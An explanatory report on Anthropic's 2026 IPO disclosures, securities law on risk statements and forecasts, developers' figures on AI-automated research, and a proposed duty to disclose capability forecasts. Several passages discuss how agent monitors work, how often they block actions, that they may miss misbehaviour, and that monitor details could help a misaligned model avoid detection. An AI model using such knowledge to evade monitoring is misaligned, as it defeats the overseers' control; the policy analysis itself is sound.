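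Anthropic also told investors that speaking publicly about AI's dangers could harm the company. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) quotes its warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. In such a case, Anthropic's warnings could be evidence that it foresaw the harm. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also thought its views on safety might bring "political backlash" or selective enforcement, but expected to keep expressing them.

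### Why the law requires these warnings

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company cannot sell shares to the public until its registration statement takes effect. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, sets out the required contents in Regulation S-K. Item 105 requires the company to discuss the material factors that make the investment "speculative or risky". SEC staff can review drafts and ask for changes, but the agency does not vouch for the result. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice saying so.

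A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court set this standard in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). It held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size in relation to the company.

A small chance of catastrophe can therefore be material. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion and there is a 1% chance that one of its models will cause a disaster that bankrupts it. The expected loss to shareholders is $20 billion, which few investors would ignore.

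Item 303 of the regulation comes closest to requiring a forecast. A company must describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. In 1989 guidance, the SEC distinguished this duty from anticipating a future trend, which is optional. Anthropic knows its models are writing more of its code, so it would have to discuss that trend if the trend were reasonably likely to change its costs or sales substantially. It would not have to predict when a model might build its own successor.

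### If the registration statement is wrong

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that investors needed to avoid being misled. Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November, so a court would look at the final version rather than the October one.

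Under section 11, the company cannot defend itself by proving that it was honest and careful. This makes section 11 stricter for the company than California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which has a good-faith exception. The company's directors and its underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can escape liability if they investigated reasonably.

Suppose an investor bought 100 Anthropic shares at the $83 offering price and sued over a false statement about its safeguards after the price had fallen to $50. She could claim $33 a share, or $3,300, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause. Someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened could also claim only $33 a share, because the law does not compensate buyers for any amount above the offering price.

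The second investor might also struggle to prove that her shares came from the offering. The Supreme Court required such proof in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), and The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic's employees could sell some of their existing shares from the first day.

Buyers could recover, in total, at most the $81.3 billion the offering raised, plus the price of any extra shares the underwriters sold. California's penalty for misleading the public is far less, at $1 million. But section 11 compensates only investors, and only for the lost value of their shares. A hospital that suffered a cyberattack because it believed the same false statement would have no claim under section 11.

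### When is a forecast misleading?

Registration statements contain opinions as well as facts, and the Supreme Court explained how to judge the opinions in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought its shares argued that the statement was false even if Omnicare had believed it.

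The court disagreed. A sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it may contain a false statement of fact. But an opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. For example, if a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors would expect it to have some basis, such as advice from a lawyer. The company would not have to mention that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues had approved.

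The same reasoning applies to capability forecasts. Suppose a developer writes in its prospectus that it believes its models will do most of its research by the end of 2028. If its executives privately expect this in 2035, the statement is false. If they sincerely expect 2028 but left out a thorough internal study that pointed to 2035, investors could argue that the statement is misleading. If the study supported 2028, the developer would not be liable just because the models reached that capability later.

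Anthropic stated its largest claim as a belief, writing that AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" and have a greater effect than industrialisation or electricity. It also told investors that its researchers build economic models to predict AI's possible impact, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If those models had predicted a slow transformation, omitting that result could have made the claim misleading, even though Anthropic gave no date.

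Listed companies have more protection when they make forecasts. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which are statements about future plans, results or events. The safe harbour protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company identifies it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings. Several appeals courts have said that this protection applies whatever the executives believed.

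Under section 27A of the Securities Act, the safe harbour does not cover statements "made in connection with an initial public offering". It also covers only companies that already have to file regular reports with the SEC. The usual justification is that a new company has no past public reports for investors to check its claims against. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could therefore publish a forecast about automated research with more protection than Anthropic had in its prospectus.

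Anthropic still had some defences. An older SEC rule protects certain projections and plans if the company had a reasonable basis for them and acted in good faith. Courts may also find that clear warnings kept a forecast from misleading anyone.

Now that Anthropic is listed, the safe harbour can cover its new forecasts. The company must also keep reporting material risks and known trends to the SEC. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over a pure omission, meaning silence that does not make anything the company has said misleading. A listed company therefore runs less risk of an investor lawsuit by withholding a forecast than by publishing a misleading one.

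### The filing and the public warnings

Amodei has been more precise in public about catastrophe than Anthropic was in its filing. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would go "really, really badly". Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that he meant outcomes such as destabilised societies and severe misuse as well as threats to human existence. Anthropic gave no probability in the filing's sentence on existential risk and wrote that "concerns have been raised". An investor could not learn from that sentence that the chief executive shared those concerns.

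The filing is also vaguer about timing. In a warning about swarms of AI agents published six weeks before the filing, Amodei gave a period of six to 12 months. Anthropic told investors that such systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", but did not say when.

The filing compares better with Anthropic's public statements on the subject of research automation. In its June post, Anthropic said full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI. Investors learned from the filing that Anthropic's models were already doing some of its safety research and that its alignment tests might become less reliable. Those details are at least as worrying as the public statement and more useful for judging the danger.

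Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company. He complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Defenders can reply that Amodei can use an essay to discuss what might happen to humanity and what governments should do, but Anthropic has to use a prospectus to explain what might happen to an investment. The State of AI, a website about the industry, predicted in September that the company would describe catastrophic risk in terms of regulation, liability and damage to its reputation.

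This defence explains why Anthropic described threats to humanity as threats to its business, but it does not fully explain why Anthropic gave no probability, since investors also care how likely a disaster is. Someone who sued over the omission of Amodei's 25% figure would probably still lose. Companies rarely attach probabilities to their risk factors, and newspapers had already reported the figure, so Anthropic could argue that repeating it would have told the market nothing new.

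Legal pressures may explain much of the wording. Securities law gives a company reason to warn about every serious risk, but a statement that the company itself expects a disaster could help anyone who later sues over one. Writing that others have raised concerns warns investors without saying that the company expects a disaster.

Companies also must not describe something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet for allegedly doing this with a security flaw in its Google+ social network. Anthropic was careful to write that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

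David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety". His objection would remain even if the filing were as frank as Amodei's essays. Investors had 93 pages of warnings and paid more than the company had planned to ask.

### What a public benefit corporation must report

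Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law requires a public benefit corporation to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of those affected, and the standards it uses to measure progress. It must also give objective facts about how well the company has met those objectives, and assess its success.

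Unless its charter or bylaws require it, the company does not have to publish this statement or use a standard set by an outside body. It does not have to make forecasts either, but its board could choose forecast accuracy as one of its standards and report how accurate the company's past predictions were. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, said that Anthropic's public benefit disclosures described effort rather than results. If that is also true of its statutory statement, Anthropic may not be giving shareholders all the facts that Delaware requires.

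Members of the public cannot sue to make directors balance these interests properly, but shareholders can if together they own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less. Listing Anthropic has therefore made such a lawsuit much more practical. At the offering price, 2% of the company would have cost about $22 billion, whereas about 24,100 shares would meet the $2 million threshold.

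Anthropic's shareholders have less chance of changing the company's direction by voting. Its founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Delaware courts also defer to directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. A shareholder who sued only because they thought Anthropic should move more slowly would probably lose.

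### A Public Risk Statement

Chakravorti proposed that Anthropic file a "Public Risk Statement" in addition to its prospectus, describing the harms its products could cause the public. The prospectus mentions many of these harms, but only as possible costs to the company.

Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company might then have to pay for the damage itself, which is a risk to shareholders, but the victims also face the risk that nobody will be able to compensate them.

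Shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, so their risk can be much smaller than the public's. Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion has a 1% chance of causing an AI disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but shareholders' expected loss is at most $20 billion. A prospectus could describe the shareholders' risk perfectly and still leave out four-fifths of the expected damage. Mowshowitz made the same point when he observed that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

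Chakravorti's proposal draws on the Register of AI Risks & Remedies, a list of 103 entries he assembled in a research collaboration with Oxfam. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material. He wants the statement to explain who checks an AI system's work, and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that future investors need this information too, because the cost of checking AI's work may reduce the productivity gains that customers are paying for.

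The register shows that harm often falls on people outside the company, but it is a weaker guide to what Anthropic should report. Its examples involve many organisations, and Anthropic could reasonably refuse to account for a Dutch fraud algorithm it did not build. The register also records past harms. To help the public prepare for more capable models, a Public Risk Statement would also need forecasts, such as who would be at risk if models became able to attack well-defended networks and when the company expected that to happen.

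Anthropic might object that it already publishes safety reports and that another document would give its opponents more material for lawsuits. It also considered people outside the company in its prospectus, where it wrote that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood", according to The New Republic. A separate statement would be most useful if it estimated how large such harms might be and who would suffer them. As a modest start, Anthropic's board could include those estimates in the biennial statement that Delaware already requires, and publish it without waiting for a new law.

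### Keeping quiet before an offering

Securities law also restricts what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares. Before it files a registration statement, it generally may not make offers to the public, and the SEC may treat publicity that builds interest in the shares as an offer. After filing, it may make written offers only through the prospectus or documents that meet special conditions. If it breaks these rules, buyers may have a year to demand their money back.

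A company can announce a planned offering in a brief notice under the SEC's Rule 135. Anthropic (2026) used one on 1 June to disclose that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. Anthropic did not give a price or the number of shares, or mention what AI might soon be able to do.

The rules are especially strict about forecasts. During an offering, a company that already reports to the SEC can generally keep publishing the kind of forward-looking information it regularly releases. A company going public has a narrower exemption that covers only factual information of the kind it regularly gives customers and suppliers. When Anthropic released two models on 9 November, it could more easily justify publishing their test results than a prediction about their successors.

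Executives also have to be careful in interviews. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company went public. Google added it to its registration statement, which exposed the company to liability for the interview's contents.

These restrictions are meant to prevent a company from driving up its share price with exciting predictions while keeping its prospectus cautious. But they also give the company a reason to stop warning the public just as it is raising money to build more powerful systems.

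Anthropic kept publishing while it prepared its offering. Fortune (2026) reported that it published its post about AI building itself on 4 June, three days after announcing its confidential draft. Amodei published his essay on pacing 44 days before the public filing. The SEC protects some communications made more than 30 days before a filing, and does not count a confidential draft as a filing for this purpose. To be protected, the communication must not mention the offering, and the company must take reasonable steps to stop it from circulating further during the final 30 days. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to take old forecasts off its website when the public has most reason to read them.

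In a video for investors during the offering, Amodei said that if people managed AI well, "we can create an age of miracles" (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). He also said that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully. A court would probably consider the prediction too vague to mislead an investor, so the law did little to discourage it. A dated forecast with a probability would have been more informative but carried a greater legal risk.

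Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day trading began, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. That sounds firmer than the industry-wide condition that Mowshowitz found in the filing. Investors might have a claim for fraud if they could show that Amodei did not mean it, so going public has given Anthropic another reason to be careful about what it promises.

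OpenAI has yet to face these questions. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was considering delaying its IPO. On 1 December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that OpenAI now expected to go public in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered both targets because investors had shown less interest than it expected.

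If OpenAI uses the confidential process, it will have to publish its registration statement at least 15 days before its roadshow. Anthropic left exactly 15 days between the two. OpenAI will also have to decide whether to tell investors that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it repeats the target, it may have to disclose any serious internal doubts about meeting it. If it leaves the target out, investors and the public will have reason to ask whether OpenAI still believes in it.

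## What do developers reveal about progress inside the laboratory?

Anthropic told investors that AI was doing more of its research, but not how quickly this was improving its models. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily published much more detailed figures on this. Each company chose what to measure and did most of the measuring itself, so the value of the figures depends on its methods.

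### Anthropic's figures from June

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic distinguished engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The paper's best-known figure, that Claude produced more than 80% of Anthropic's code, concerns engineering. Anthropic counted lines that entered its production code and that its software could attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the software misses some of Claude's work and other programs generate some of the remaining lines. It also excluded scripts and experimental code, which its leaders include when they say 90% or more. This may explain part of the gap between the company's official and unofficial numbers.

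Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they could produce four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

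Some of the research figures came from controlled tests. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic cautioned that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result does not imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster.

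In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

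Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what Claude would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the first copy's idea or the researcher's was better. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice could be improved on, and in a footnote it described a second set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. In that set, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Weighting the two sets equally would give Claude a win rate of about 42%, but neither set is a random sample of research decisions.

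### Why AI's share of the code does not measure the speed of research

A company can automate all its programming without doing research much faster. Developers also have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes the effect of speeding up only part of a process. Let *f* be the fraction of the original time that the part takes, and let *s* be how many times faster it becomes. The whole process then speeds up by:

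1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including 40 spent writing code. If AI makes that work ten times faster, the coding takes four days and the whole project takes 64, a speedup of about 1.6 times. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 60 days. AI might write 100% of the code in both cases, so readers could not tell from that percentage how much time the company had saved. At Anthropic, for instance, human review became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code.

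*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more direct measures. A company could report how its researchers divide their time, or what share of its research spending goes to capital, such as computers, instead of wages. The capital share should rise if AI takes over researchers' work, but it could also rise because chips have become more expensive, so outsiders would need both measures to interpret the change.

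### The research automation index

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development is done by AI. Raj explained in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation. At level 0 AI is not involved. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works without human involvement.

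Anthropic rated 26% of its work in August at level 4, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% at level 3 or above. None of the work it measured had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that the ratings came from records of employees' work, including Slack messages, and that Anthropic called the index a prototype. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that the industry has no standard method.

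The index is better than a count of lines because it covers more kinds of work and accounts for human supervision. But a task that AI leads could be trivial or important, and AI could take longer to do it than a person would. The index therefore shows who does the work but not how much faster the company's models are improving.

Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any time on its most-used internal platform, where a monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in August. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people saw about 50 of them. Anthropic's figures show how active the monitors are, but a low blocking rate could mean either that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed most of their misbehavior.

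Anthropic also reported that 6% of its research computing went to safety work in one week of July. Some safety research needs a lot of human effort and little computing, so this share is an imperfect guide to how seriously a company takes safety. Regular reports of the figure would be more useful, because they would show whether safety research was keeping up as the company grew.

### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

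Anthropic's own estimates of its overall progress are much lower than its productivity figures. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report that accompanies the model, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Its estimate in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Neither figure amounts to a doubling, even though AI was writing most of the code.

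METR investigated the same question from 12 August to 29 October, with access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. It measured the company's progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included unreleased Anthropic models.

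Taking other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, with great uncertainty. On a simple reading, if progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. AI's own contribution would then be less than a doubling, at about 1.7 times.

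In informal polls, employees using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought. But the estimate could be roughly right for individual tasks without contradicting METR's conclusion. By Amdahl's law, if AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would be done about 1.8 times as fast.

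METR noted that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so the index may overstate improvement in messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. Outsiders face a larger problem because they can't examine most of the evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

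Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would help others go faster. He also promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

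METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

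Anthropic also showed METR some of its forecasts. A German version of METR's summary, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists predicted measurements for future models among the internal data Anthropic shared. If the translation is accurate, Anthropic already has the kind of forecasts that a disclosure duty would cover.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI has published a different measure, perplexity. In its statement of 30 November, it called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and said it had decided to publish its models' scores over time. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained the scores in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

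Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text kept out of training. Let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next. The log-perplexity is:

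−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Lower is better for both, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1. For example, two models might give these probabilities to four tokens in a line of code:

| Actual next token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| for | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| i | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| in | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| range | 0.25 | 0.50 |
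| **Log-perplexity** | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| **Perplexity** | 3.16 | 1.78 |

Model A's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about three equally likely tokens, and model B's to a choice among fewer than two.

OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase. It reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model scored about 0.76, and Pachocki said it was the first to start producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. These differences compound with each token. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the later model would typically give a 100-token passage of this code about three million times the probability that GPT-4 gave it.

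Pachocki argued that perplexity would remain useful after models had outgrown today's benchmarks. He expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity between about 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks AI might conceivably produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. But he wrote that he did not know what the new capabilities would be, so a hospital could not use his forecast to decide what to defend against.

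Perplexity also does not measure everything that makes a model capable. OpenAI acknowledges that it misses the large gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model works through a problem in steps before answering. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz pointed out that perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly through reasoning and other later training. Anyone relying on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress. The comparison with IQ is also loose. An IQ score ranks someone against other people, but a log-perplexity of 0.76 does not show whether a model is better or worse than a human programmer.

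Comparing companies' scores is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total log-loss of 200 before dividing by the number of tokens. One splits the file into 250 tokens and scores 0.80, while the other splits it into 200 and scores 1.00. Dividing by bytes instead gives both a score of 0.20. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested a measure of this kind for future comparisons. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for one of its models. It could compare that score directly with OpenAI's because it used the same tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data. The public and most other developers do not have that data.

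OpenAI attributed most of the improvement in its scores in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic, but the two findings may not conflict, since OpenAI was describing pretraining and METR was measuring benchmark results.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are harder to assess because none of them is known to have published a counterpart to Anthropic's automation index or OpenAI's perplexity series. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own perplexity scores. Google DeepMind reports benchmark results for the models it releases, including tests of AI research and software engineering, but those results do not show how quickly its own research is progressing.

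In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) noted that Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR, an outside group, access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal deployment risk across several companies. xAI was not among the four. Officials may know more than the public about Google and xAI because both, unlike Meta, have signed the part of the European Code that requires timeline estimates.

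This comparison could be unfair to companies that use AI less in their research and so have less to report. But when a company reports nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether this is the reason.

### What should companies disclose?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, disagreed about a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. But in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they proposed four measures that companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require.

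- Companies would tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, as defined by their own safety plans. They could do so anonymously through a government institute.
- They would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- They would publish their safety cases, meaning their arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary. Regulators would not have to approve them.
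- Employees who reported serious risks or violations of the law would have legal protection.

Anthropic and OpenAI already meet the second measure, and California now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Anthropic's published risk reports partly serve as safety cases, although outsiders cannot check the redacted parts. The companies have done worse on the first measure. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's leap in hacking ability before releasing the model, but METR's report in November covered another Anthropic model that had finished training in July. At the rate Anthropic described in June, the length of tasks AI can complete could nearly double in those roughly four months.

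Charnock and colleagues set out in more detail what companies should disclose about the models they use internally for important work such as AI research. They listed 15 questions in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. In the table below, Anthropic gets two points for a category if the public can find answers to most of its questions, one point if the public can find answers to some, and no points otherwise.

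| Category | What the public can learn | What remains unclear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Unreleased models are improving faster on Anthropic's benchmark index | How much computing goes to running internal models instead of public ones | 1 |
| Usage | AI leads 26% of research and development; about 30,000 agents work at once | What share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews | 2 |
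| Safety mitigations | A monitor checks every agent action on the main platform; a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the safeguards and found new weaknesses | How many harmful actions the monitors miss | 2 |
| Governance | Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before using Mythos Preview widely; people see about 50 flagged transcripts a week | Which internal uses it prohibits, and who can use unreleased models | 1 |

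Six points out of eight is a good result for a company in an industry with few disclosure rules. But the score makes Anthropic look better than it should, because it counts answers without testing whether they are correct. One particularly important missing answer is the share of training-system changes that a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues place this measure among their four highest priorities. Anthropic has said that Claude writes code faster than people can review it, and the public ought to know if human review is becoming rarer.

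Neither proposal requires a forecast. Kokotajlo and Ball's first measure applies once a company has observed a capability, and Charnock and colleagues ask about models already in use. Both proposals would shorten the period when only the developer knows what its models can do, but they wouldn't give anyone time to prepare before a capability existed.

### Designing a duty to disclose forecasts

It would be better to require disclosure on a fixed schedule than only after a public statement or written forecast, since companies could avoid disclosing by making neither. Every large developer would report each quarter on the forecasts it uses to plan training, security and hiring. A company that claimed to have no forecasts would have to explain how it decides which safeguards its next models will need. If an executive made a public forecast about the company's own models between reports, the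 company would have to file the supporting evidence within, say, 30 days.

A developer might, for example, report a 15% chance that one of its models could complete half of 100 research tasks without human help by June 2027, and a 45% chance by the end of that year. Outside researchers would choose the tasks, each of which would take a skilled person about a week. The developer would explain its evidence and assumptions, such as how much computing power it expected to have, and say what result over the next three months would change its forecast. It would also list its earlier forecasts and how they had turned out.

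Following Belfield's approach, developers could tell the public which capability they forecast, with dates and probabilities, and tell a government office the rest. Kokotajlo and Ball suggest anonymous reports through a government institute. This would reduce the risk to individual companies, but there are so few frontier developers that people could often guess which one had made a report. Publishing only an average would hide important differences. If five developers expected a dangerous capability in 2027, 2030, 2031, 2032 and 2034, the median would be 2031, four years after the earliest forecast, so the office should also publish the earliest date.

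Charnock and colleagues propose reports on internal models every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of them changes significantly. The same rule could apply to forecasts, with a significant change defined as a shift of ten percentage points in the probability for the coming year. Otherwise, a company could wait almost three months to reveal that it expected a dangerous model much sooner. Companies might revise their forecasts in steps of nine points to avoid an early report, so the office would also need to compare each report with the one from a year earlier.

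A regular reporting schedule would also help companies that have recently sold shares. thezvi suggested that Anthropic might be unable to publish its perplexity scores until a quiet period ended on 14 December, and that investors might ask why the figures had not been in its prospectus. If a law set the date and content of each report, the company's lawyers would have fewer decisions to worry about, although the company would still be liable for false statements unless Congress gave it some protection.

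Someone outside the company must be able to check its forecasts. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders detailed access, but the public may still have to take the outsiders' conclusions largely on trust. METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Any evaluator should have the same right, and a government office should be able to read the unredacted version. Evaluators should also be independent. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, but AI companies have given it free computing and access to their models, which it also uses for its own research.

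An evaluator could check whether a forecast was reasonable without waiting to see whether it comes true, by asking whether the company had used its best data and whether its public forecast matched the one it used for planning. A developer that told the public it expected a capability in 2032 but was building security on the assumption that it would arrive in 2028 would have to explain the difference.

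### What disclosure would cost

Companies would worry about trade secrets. METR quoted Anthropic's explanation that it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and OpenAI admitted that its perplexity scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that such numbers could not be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI had chosen to publish them. That argument works better for results than for methods. A rival might copy the training change that caused a speedup, but it would learn little about how to speed up from knowing only that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast. A duty could therefore require companies to publish how fast they expect to progress but let them give the reasons only to officials.

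Disclosing even a bare result can encourage a race. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one developer revealed that it was moving much more of its computing to internal research, competitors might feel they had to follow. They suggest publishing only high-level or normalised figures, such as an index that starts at 100, and sending exact amounts to regulators or to third parties under confidentiality agreements. This would help less with forecasts, because the date itself may alarm rivals.

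Security is a better reason for secrecy. Details of how a company monitors its agents could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid detection. A company can tell the public that it monitors every action its agents take without revealing what the monitor looks for. Officials would still need the sensitive details, and the government would have to protect the reports because an office holding every developer's plans would attract spies.

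Reporting would also take staff time. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come when a company first sets up its system, because the company already produces much of the information for safety reports and for the quarterly summaries that state laws require. Forecasting with probabilities and fixed tests would be extra work for some companies, but it would cost little compared with training a frontier model. A company that cannot say when it expects to need stronger safeguards may not have them in time.

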